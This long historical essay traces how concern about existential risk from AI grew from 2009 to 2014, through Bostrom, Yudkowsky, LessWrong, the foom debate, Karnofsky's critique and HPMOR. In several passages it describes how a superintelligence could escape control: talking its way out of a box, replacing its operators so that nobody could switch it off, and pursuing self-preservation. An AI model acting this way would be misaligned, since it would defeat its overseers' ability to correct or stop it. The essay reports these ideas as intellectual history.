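# How Concern About Existential Risk from AI Took Shape, 2009 to 2014

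## The ideas and institutions in place by 2009

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2009 the people who took it seriously met mainly on mailing lists and a couple of blogs. Their only institutional support came from a small American nonprofit and a few researchers at Oxford. By January 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a bestselling book about the risk, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had publicly voiced the fear, and prominent AI researchers had signed an open letter on keeping the technology beneficial. The argument changed much less over those years than its audience did. Most of it was in print before 2009, and parts of it were more than a century old.

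### The concepts

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. For a whole country or people, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a disaster could be existential even if the human species survived, so long as the loss of its prospects was permanent. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term that covers more disasters, such as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Bostrom did not count such a war as existential because humanity could recover.

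Bostrom treated these risks separately because people have learned to handle danger by trial and error, and nobody can learn from extinction that way. Earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents have happened many times, and people developed habits and institutions to deal with them.

The 2002 paper treated AI as one risk among many. Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. In his brief illustration of the AI risk, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

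A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The usual account of how one might arrive quickly comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. The passage gives no estimate of how long each round of redesign would take, and much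 later disagreement has been about this.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the event the name by which most people first heard of it, the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that greater-than-human intelligence would probably appear within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that human extinction was one possible result.

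Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, later tried a version of this in three role-playing sessions between 2002 and 2005, playing an AI confined to a box while another person acted as its gatekeeper. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, all three gatekeepers let the AI out. The sessions made the point memorable, but three games among acquaintances are weak evidence about machines.

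"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. An AI can be unfriendly without hating anyone if its goals take no account of people. Yudkowsky wrote about the idea at length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He later argued that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but should also expect their designs to contain mistakes and the machine to keep changing as it learned.

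### The worry in four premises

Stripped of its vocabulary, the case for concern rests on four claims.

1. Machines could come to exceed human beings at nearly all intellectual work.
2. The change could be fast, leaving people little time to react.
3. The machines' goals need not be ours. Someone would have to give them goals that are good for humanity, and get this right.
4. A mistake could be irreversible, because a machine more capable than its makers could stop them from correcting it.

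Each of the four claims is worded with "could" or "need not", so someone who accepts them all must think a disaster is possible but may still think it unlikely or far off.

None of the four ideas was new in 2009. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces who first published each one. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and recommended destroying them all. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. By 1959 Good had outlined the intelligence explosion, adding that it might lead to utopia or to extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

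In 1970 Good answered the objection that people could switch the machine off. He argued that the machine could recommend who its operators should be and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. Good wanted an association to study the question and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and he was looking for earlier versions of ideas he already held. A reader complained beneath the post that it left out all the qualified people who doubted the argument, and Muehlhauser answered by asking for examples from before 1993. His list is therefore poor evidence of what scientists in general thought, though it is good evidence that the ideas were available. Anyone with a decent library could have assembled the whole argument by 1970, but for decades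 hardly anyone did, so something other than the premises must have been missing before 2009.

Bostrom sharpened the claim about goals in 2003 by introducing the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. If so, a machine could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal.

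### The people and the bodies they worked through

The people who took up these ideas often met on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities far beyond their present limits. Muehlhauser credits the list with many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outsiders cannot easily check who thought of what.

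Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, left school after the eighth grade and taught himself. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its tax filing gave the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and that remained the mission until 2006. The institute later became known for warning about self-improving AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

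Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in Sweden before going to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow. In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom obtained a small part of it, enough to pay a few people for three years. He used the money to found the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group for what he called big-picture questions.

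For its first few years FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or implants that improve memory. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the staff had discussed AI risk for years but had not made it a core part of their academic research. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, warns that his history is not unbiased, but he has little reason to understate the institute's early work on AI. FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one topic among several. Bostrom began a book on existential risk the following year, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest of the book.

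The most widely read of the three outlets was a blog, Overcoming Bias. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI, started it in November 2006 with the institute's backing. It was about how to form true beliefs despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice that appeared within days, named Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the founders. A few dozen people contributed, but according to the blog's *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In late 2008 the two argued there at length about whether an AI could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely, and was an early and capable critic of the idea within the circle.

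Yudkowsky wrote daily for the blog from August 2007. These essays became the core of the Sequences, his linked series on reasoning, minds and AI. In *Overcoming Bias*, he puts the blog's traffic at around a quarter of a million pageviews a month, though this doesn't directly measure how many people were reading.

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces Yudkowsky's two years of essays on reasoning to his concern about AI. He had run a mailing list called SL4, devoted to superintelligence and related subjects, and its members' reasoning exasperated him. He withdrew to work on AI safety alone but made less progress than he wanted, so he decided to teach the habits of thought he believed the work required, hoping to find and train other researchers. In February 2009 he moved his essays to LessWrong, a new community blog. In its summary of that year, the Singularity Institute called the site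 a key venue for recruitment. Readers with no interest in AI could come to learn about clear thinking and encounter the argument about AI risk as they read.

### Chronology, 2009 to January 2015

Most of these dates come from the *Timeline of AI safety* and its companion, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

- **February–March 2009:** Yudkowsky launches LessWrong, with a test version on 26 February and open posting from 5 March.
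- **28 February 2010:** Yudkowsky publishes the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a serial that runs until March 2015.
- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind.
- **January 2011:** FHI holds its first conference explicitly about AI.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
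- **13 February 2013:** The psychiatrist and LessWrong contributor Scott Alexander starts the blog Slate Star Codex.
- **July 2013:** The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk launches in Cambridge.
- **26 January 2014:** Google announces that it has bought DeepMind, and sets up an AI ethics board.
- **March–May 2014:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, forms in the Boston area.
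- **July–September 2014:** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears, first in Britain and then in the United States.
- **October 2014:** Musk calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat".
- **2 December 2014:** Hawking tells the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute brings AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and Hawking, Musk and leading researchers sign its open letter.

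Five of the thirteen entries fall in 2014. Some of that clustering is real, but volunteers compiled the timelines afterwards and chose events that had come to look important. The order of events is more reliable, and it rules out some explanations. For instance, the published version of *Superintelligence* cannot have led Google to set up an ethics board, because Google did so about six months before the book came out. A draft could have had an influence, since Sandberg reports that an early manuscript circulated among attendees of the January 2011 conference, where Hassabis was a speaker. The chronology doesn't show whether he read it or, if he did, whether it affected him.

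The evidence on how the concern spread consists of the texts themselves, surveys of readers and of AI researchers, counts of newspaper articles, personal testimony and donation records, and academic studies of the movement. A source may show that an idea was available, that people read it, that they believed it, or that it changed what they did. A dated essay establishes only that the idea was available. Traffic figures help show whether people read it, and survey answers help show whether they believed it. A donation proves that somebody acted, but the reasons usually have to come from the donor.

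## What the LessWrong archive shows

Most of what people wrote on LessWrong between 2009 and 2014 is still online, with dates and vote totals, so anyone can check who made which argument about AI, who objected, and how readers responded to the objection. The archive also includes some of the best early criticism of the Singularity Institute, by someone who later explained in detail why he had changed his mind.

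### How the site worked

Anyone could read LessWrong, and registered users could write posts and comments and vote on other people's. The votes a writer received added up to a public score called karma. Editors promoted the posts they thought best to the front page, while shorter or rougher pieces went into a separate Discussion section, added in 2010. Users also announced local meetups, where some readers got to know each other. The votes give a fair idea of what registered users admired, but they are weaker evidence of what users believed, because people will upvote a clear post that they think is wrong.

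Early March 2009, the date given by the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is a better date for LessWrong's public opening than 1 February 2009, which some reference works give. The February date is before even the test version. Scott Alexander marked the anniversary on 13 March 2014 with a post called *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, which puts the opening on 6 March 2009, within a day of when Yudkowsky opened posting to everyone.

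For LessWrong's first eight weeks, until the end of April 2009, Yudkowsky barred discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, users joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The site's About page said the rule was meant to prevent "topic drift" while the community was new. Yudkowsky had just spent months writing about AI on Overcoming Bias, and many of its readers were moving to LessWrong with him. When a thread about users' oddest beliefs turned to AI, a user stopped it and said the subject had to wait until May.

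Yudkowsky openly explained why he started with reasoning in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a post from March 2009. He wrote that many good causes need slightly more rationality than usual before people can see the case for them, and that his own cause had stalled for lack of it. In 2012 Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, gave a more practical reason. He said a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and enough able people who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to build a movement before it could get either. LessWrong was one of his main examples of how it had done so.

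### From human bias to human values

The Sequences contain hundreds of essays, most of which do not mention AI. Three of them show how a reader could start with everyday mistakes in reasoning and come to see a superintelligent machine as dangerous.

*Scope Insensitivity* (2007) describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at stake, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. They offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundred times as many birds raised the offer by only a tenth. Yudkowsky argued that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how that picture makes them feel. A reader who accepts this explanation has a reason to distrust their own calm on hearing that billions of people could die.

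*Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) depends on an unusual idea of intelligence. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a later post by a reader, gives the definition common on the site, describing intelligence as the ability to work out how to steer reality in a chosen direction with the resources available. Yudkowsky used this idea to answer people who wanted an AI that would only answer questions and so would need no goals. He argued that it would need goals just to decide how to think, because it would have to choose what to learn and then pick a good answer out of a vast number of possible ones. On this view, a machine can be dangerous without anger, ambition or consciousness if it is very good at bringing about particular outcomes.

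*Value Is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving out one part of what people value could destroy almost all the worth of the future, so a design that was nearly right could still be a disaster. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine with nearly all human values but no equivalent of boredom, which might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

The evidence weakens with each step. The bird study is an experiment. The account of intelligence is a definition, which may be useful but can't be tested. The claim about values rests on a thought experiment in which a very powerful machine pursues one fixed description of the good and nobody can correct it. Someone who had learned to trust Yudkowsky on psychology could easily extend that trust to his claim about values, for which he had much less evidence.

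### Hanson and Yudkowsky on speed

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about whether a machine could become that powerful before anyone corrected it. The institute later published the exchange, with a transcript of their live debate in 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in one AI's abilities. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander later compared the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Scopes trial.

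Yudkowsky predicted that at some point a single AI would improve itself over weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else. It could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson also expected machines to take over most mental work, probably within a century, and the economy to grow much faster once they did. But he thought the improvement would be spread across many firms and machines that traded with and copied one another. He thought the first such machines were slightly more likely to be emulations, meaning detailed scans of human brains running on computers, than programs written from scratch.

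Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better ones, and keep everything private until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw further ahead than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

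In the 2011 debate he made a similar point by comparing minds to cities. A city like New York is powerful mostly because of what is already in it, and a better-designed city in the desert would attract few people. He argued that a mind is likewise powerful because it knows many things. An AI that started out knowing almost nothing, a "brain in a box in a basement", would be competing with the whole world's accumulated knowledge.

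Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two separated about five million years ago, which is too little time for evolution to build much complicated new machinery, and their brains have almost the same areas, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. He concluded that a small change in design had made an enormous difference, and he thought one or two more insights of that kind might be enough for a machine to pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that language had let people accumulate culture for a very long time, and that a group of slightly better-designed humans, left alone in a forest, would still lose to everyone else.

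They also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard, because two AIs that formed their own concepts would in effect think in different languages. If so, a leading project's gains would stay with that project. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as other technologies had, which would make sharing easy.

About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that could be tested by then. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a project to type in the world's knowledge as logical statements, was a dead end, and that AI would come before brain emulation. Hanson was right that designs would converge and that improvements would spread between projects. He also did better on hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, while Hanson expected progress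 to come from running old methods on much more computing power. Overall, the review puts Hanson slightly ahead.

None of these side predictions directly tests whether a leap can happen. The ease of sharing is stronger evidence against one project leaving everyone behind than against fast progress. Hanson also conceded to the 2011 audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, and said that somebody ought to be working on it. Readers could therefore side with Hanson and still think the risk deserved attention.

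### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky was a tougher critic, because he was deciding whether to recommend donating to the institute. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and the institute's supporters kept asking him to assess it. On GiveWell's blog (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donating to the institute was a good use of money.

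He set out his reasons at length on 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He published it only on LessWrong because he believed that everyone who would be interested would see it there, a sign of how small the audience still was. Muehlhauser read a draft and said that the complaints were generally either correct or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained.

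Karnofsky's opening objection was that a "Friendly" AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute built a superintelligent machine, wrote a seemingly airtight argument that its goals were good, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the argument, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He quoted a comment by the LessWrong user Wei Dai about cryptography, where even after decades of practice researchers still prove that a scheme is secure and then discover that the proof, or the definition of security behind it, was wrong. Karnofsky wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them, and that this plan allowed no tests.

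Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was very hard, and said the institute had spent much of its effort showing people why their first twenty solutions would fail. He thought that unless somebody had a safer alternative, the objection proved only that theory could reduce the risk but not remove it. Karnofsky disagreed, replying that even if his own alternative failed, there might be safer approaches that nobody had yet thought of.

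That alternative was "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software works like a tool or can easily be made to, and that a very powerful tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. The closest thing to a discussion he could find was *Dreams of Friendliness*, and he thought its answer was vague.

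Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique, then argued that "just make suggestions" is simpler to say in English than to build into a program. A planning program that could outdo human experts would have to model the world, search through an enormous number of plans and explain the best one to a person. Some plans would be impossible to check. If the program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users would have to trust the answer. Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans people can understand would not solve the problem either, and borrowed an example from a commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

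He also denied that most software waits for approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could review them. He answered the charge of neglect by noting that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not found tool AI obvious either. He argued that whichever design proved best, people would need specialists who could see how it might go wrong, and the institute hoped to train them. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might build an agent.

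Karnofsky had already considered that last possibility. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would be very unlikely to apply the institute's theory first. Yudkowsky made the stronger case about whether tools would be safe, but he did less to show that the institute's own plans would make anyone safer, which was what a donor needed to know.

Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He thought ordinary AI tools might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless, and he compared the work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He suggested that "intelligent" and "friendly" might not be separate qualities in practice, since programmers judged an assistant like Apple's Siri by how helpful it was. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction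 between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

In reply, Muehlhauser made a version of the case that did not need a sudden leap. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research begun now could improve the odds. Even without an intelligence explosion, he added, hardware might be so plentiful by the time somebody wrote the right program that one AI could quickly be copied ten billion times. Yudkowsky had spent years defending the organisation with arguments for a very fast takeoff, so this was a change of emphasis, and it made Hanson's objections much less damaging.

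Karnofsky's other criticisms were about the institute itself. It had few impressive endorsements, and its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views on AI. It set itself few measurable goals, and in 2009 it had lost a large sum to theft. Its staff also seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but they lacked the achievements that might have shown it. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. He compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not prove that the writer could play.

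Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He wrote that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried hard to get endorsements, and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He did not accept worldly success as the test of rationality. Karnofsky agreed with nearly everything in the Sequences and still advised people not to donate to the institute, which is some evidence against the view that the essays worked by leading readers step by step to the conclusion about AI.

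### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and a longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describe how Karnofsky changed his views. Until 2012 he had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise supported the institute. He assumed they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state, and guessed that tool AI was one. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI, from whom he heard that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

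The largest change came with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 then convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

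Technical developments mattered as well. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect. The institute had also become better run. In 2016 Karnofsky, then leading the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority.

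Karnofsky's recollection can be checked against what he published in 2010 and 2012, which is useful because people often oversimplify when they look back on how they changed their minds. He first heard of the risk in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened, from people he met in the year he co-founded GiveWell. He spent years reading the Sequences and talking to the institute's supporters, which kept him thinking about the question but didn't settle it. He changed his mind when he saw how people outside the community responded to much the same argument.

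### Deleted posts, departing writers and silent readers

Yudkowsky deleted the site's most famous post. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it, since the threat might make them help. By this reasoning, reading the post put the reader at risk. Roko reported that the idea had given somebody nightmares. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, removed the post and banned discussion of the subject for five years. He did not believe that the argument worked, but he worried that some variant might, and he did not want other readers to become obsessed with it. The ban made "Roko's basilisk", named after the mythical creature that kills with a glance, far better known than the post would have been. In July 2014 the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All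 Time", and many outsiders first heard of LessWrong as the place where people feared it. Few users seem to have taken it very seriously, though the evidence is thin because the ban restricted discussion.

From about 2013 the archive also becomes a poorer guide to what the community was discussing. According to the EA Forum, LessWrong began to decline around the time Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and Scott Alexander began publishing most of his work on his own blog. The number and quality of posts fell, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak. Public interest in AI risk was rising fast in those years, so a count of LessWrong posts would wrongly suggest that interest was falling.

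Frequent posters may not be a representative sample, even for the busy years. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who wrote much of the material on AI, worked for the institute. After Karnofsky's critique, a user started a thread, *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden's advice*, to ask what others thought about donating. One person replied that they had last donated to a malaria charity recommended by GiveWell, whose advice they had been planning to keep following. The posts on AI don't show how common this was.

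Most readers of any forum never post, and apart from the site's own surveys there is little record of what they thought. A comment on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* describes one such reader, an accounting and finance student who had recently started reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and had read a little of LessWrong. When the commenter, a friend of his, told him about the theft, he asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's statements. The two of them searched and found no sign that one did, and the student said he would never give money to an organisation like that.

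## Yudkowsky's fiction and the stories that followed it

The Harry Potter story that the accounting student was reading is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR. It is fan fiction, a free story that uses another author's characters. In J. K. Rowling's novels, Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who dislike him, and learns at eleven that he is a wizard. In Yudkowsky's version, his aunt has married an Oxford professor, and the couple raise Harry on science, science fiction and the psychology of human error. At Hogwarts, the school for wizards, he runs experiments to find out how magic works. He hopes to use what he learns to raise living standards, explore the galaxy and end death.

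Yudkowsky posted the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on FanFiction.Net, a free archive, on 28 February 2010 and the last on 14 March 2015. The finished book has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, all about Harry's first year at school. According to the book's entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, he wrote 365,000 words in the first nine months and then slowed down enormously. More than half of the book was therefore online by about the end of 2010.

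Nobody knows how many people read it. VICE's *The Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author*, a profile from March 2015, counted 26,000 reviews on the archive and 7,000 followers on Reddit. By early 2017, Fanlore reports, there were nearly 33,000 reviews. Readers could review every chapter, so fewer than 250 people could in principle have written all 26,000, but most readers probably never left a review. Fans were devoted enough to translate parts of the story into fifteen languages, record an audiobook with 110 voice actors, and arrange more than twenty parties on four continents to celebrate the ending.

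Yudkowsky made sure these readers knew about LessWrong. He published under the name "Less Wrong", and in a note he urged readers to visit the site and start on the Sequences, which he described as the real thing behind the story. In the preface he advertised job openings at a related nonprofit and a guide to learning everything the main character knows. The story's website promoted the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. He also linked the release of new chapters to donations. Fanlore reproduces a message in which he asks someone who plans to give the institute $10,000 to provide a name, so that he can work out how close the story is to the threshold for updates every four days.

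LessWrong users also discussed the story on the site. Vaniver's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 27* (2013), opened for a single new chapter, drew 310 comments. The site's surveys give a better idea of how many users first arrived through the story.

### The 2-4-6 scene

Many chapters take their titles from psychology or logic. Chapter 8, "Positive Bias", is about a mistake people make when they test their own ideas. On the train to Hogwarts, Harry gives Hermione Granger, another new pupil, a fizzy drink and startles her into coughing it over her robes. He snaps his fingers and the stain vanishes. He challenges her to explain this, and she guesses that a charm keeps the robes clean. She pours some of the drink on Harry's robes, and that stain vanishes too. Harry tells her she is not quite right.

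Harry then sets her a puzzle. He writes down a rule about groups of three numbers, hides the paper, and tells her that 2-4-6 fits the rule. She can suggest other groups, and he will tell her whether they fit. She tries 4-6-8, 10-12-14, 1-3-5, and finally minus 3, minus 1 and 1. All of them fit, so she concludes that the numbers must go up by two. Harry warns her that only 20% of adults get the answer right. She tries 2-5-8 and 10-20-30, which also fit, and decides that the numbers must go up by equal steps, but the rule is only that they must go up.

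Hermione had tested only groups that fitted whatever rule she had in mind. If she had tried one that her rule excluded, such as 1-2-10, Harry would have said yes and she would have known that her rule was too narrow. When she returns to the stain, she asks where the drink should *not* vanish if her explanation is correct. She pours some on the floor, where it also vanishes, and realises that the charm is on the drink. An attentive reader could have worked this out before her, because in the previous chapter the man who sells the drink tells Harry that spills disappear within seconds.

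The puzzle comes from a real experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, a retrospective on his 1960 paper, describes that paper as one of the most cited in its journal's history and credits the task with showing that intelligent people make errors. Harry's advice to look for a "no" is a little too simple. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* agrees that most people fail the puzzle by trying to confirm a favourite idea, but notes that trying to disprove it is not the only rational strategy. If Harry's rule had been "even numbers going up by two", Hermione's test of 1-3-5 would have earned a "no". Looking for confirmation fails here because the true rule is broader than her guess.

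Yudkowsky had covered the same experiment in *Positive Bias: Look Into the Dark*, an essay in the Sequences, where he remarked that people can hear about the bias for days and still miss it when it matters. That is a good reason to try a story. Readers can make the mistake alongside Hermione before anyone names it, then apply the correction to a second problem. The 2014 blog post *Positive Bias* reproduces the scene so that the blogger would remember to try the game on somebody.

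The lesson doesn't clearly favour Yudkowsky's views on AI. Looking for a "no" works well when the worst result of being wrong is a splash of fizzy drink, but his argument is about a mistake that people might not survive. Karnofsky complained that the institute's plan allowed no tests, and a reader who had accepted the lesson of chapter 8 might well have agreed with him.

### Danger and power in a book without AI

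HPMOR contains no artificial intelligence. The closest thing is the Sorting Hat, a magical object that assigns pupils to school houses. Harry wonders whether it is self-aware, which leads to a conversation about consciousness while he is wearing it. Some of the book's other themes are much closer to the case for worrying about AI.

In chapter 15, Professor McGonagall makes her pupils learn safety rules before she teaches them to turn one substance into another. The transformation eventually wears off, so anyone who has swallowed or inhaled the altered substance could die later. Pupils must ask her whether an experiment is safe before they try it. The lesson is close to Bostrom's point about the limits of trial and error.

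In the wizards' history, the danger extends to whole societies. Atlantis, a powerful magical civilisation, has erased itself from time. Later the wizard Merlin, fearing that destructive magic was spreading too widely, made it impossible to learn the most powerful spells from books, so one living person has to teach them to another. Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in a 2025 interview, Gretta's *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*. He imagined a cycle in which magic nearly destroys civilisation, somebody limits it, and later wizards find ways around the limits. He left most of this theory out of the book, so readers before 2015 saw only parts of it.

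Prophecies warn that Harry himself may end the world, and the villain, Voldemort, takes them seriously. He captures Harry, forces him to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying the world, and then orders his followers to kill him anyway. Harry escapes by using a kind of magic his captors don't know he has. A reader who knew Vinge's prisoner with the slow-thinking jailers could see Harry in that role. The vow also resembles the institute's aim of giving a powerful mind safe goals before it can resist them.

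Yudkowsky told Gretta that Harry is himself at eighteen "with my Wisdom and Constitution scores reversed and all the brakes taken off". Yudkowsky turned eighteen in 1997, three years before he co-founded an institute to build a self-improving AI. One can reasonably read the book partly as a criticism of his younger self, a clever boy who means well and moves too fast.

Other parts of the plot are less helpful to the AI argument. Harry reverses the story's most painful loss, Hermione's death. He also wins the final confrontation with a brilliant last-minute idea, whereas the case for concern depends on there being no such rescue. He ends the book planning to heal the sick and restore their youth, which could leave a reader more excited about enormous power than afraid of it. HPMOR could have made the idea of a world-ending mistake familiar, but it gives no reason to think that machines will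 make one.

James Miller, an economist who had given money to the Singularity Institute, thought the book helped less directly. In *Singularity Rising* (2012), he called it an "excellent marketing strategy" for a pseudoscientific-sounding prediction of apocalypse, because lessons in rationality might get readers past their initial disbelief. He also thought it "profoundly arrogant" of Yudkowsky to assume that more rational people would come to agree with him, although Miller himself did. His account is good evidence of how a supporter understood the strategy, but he didn't measure whether it worked.

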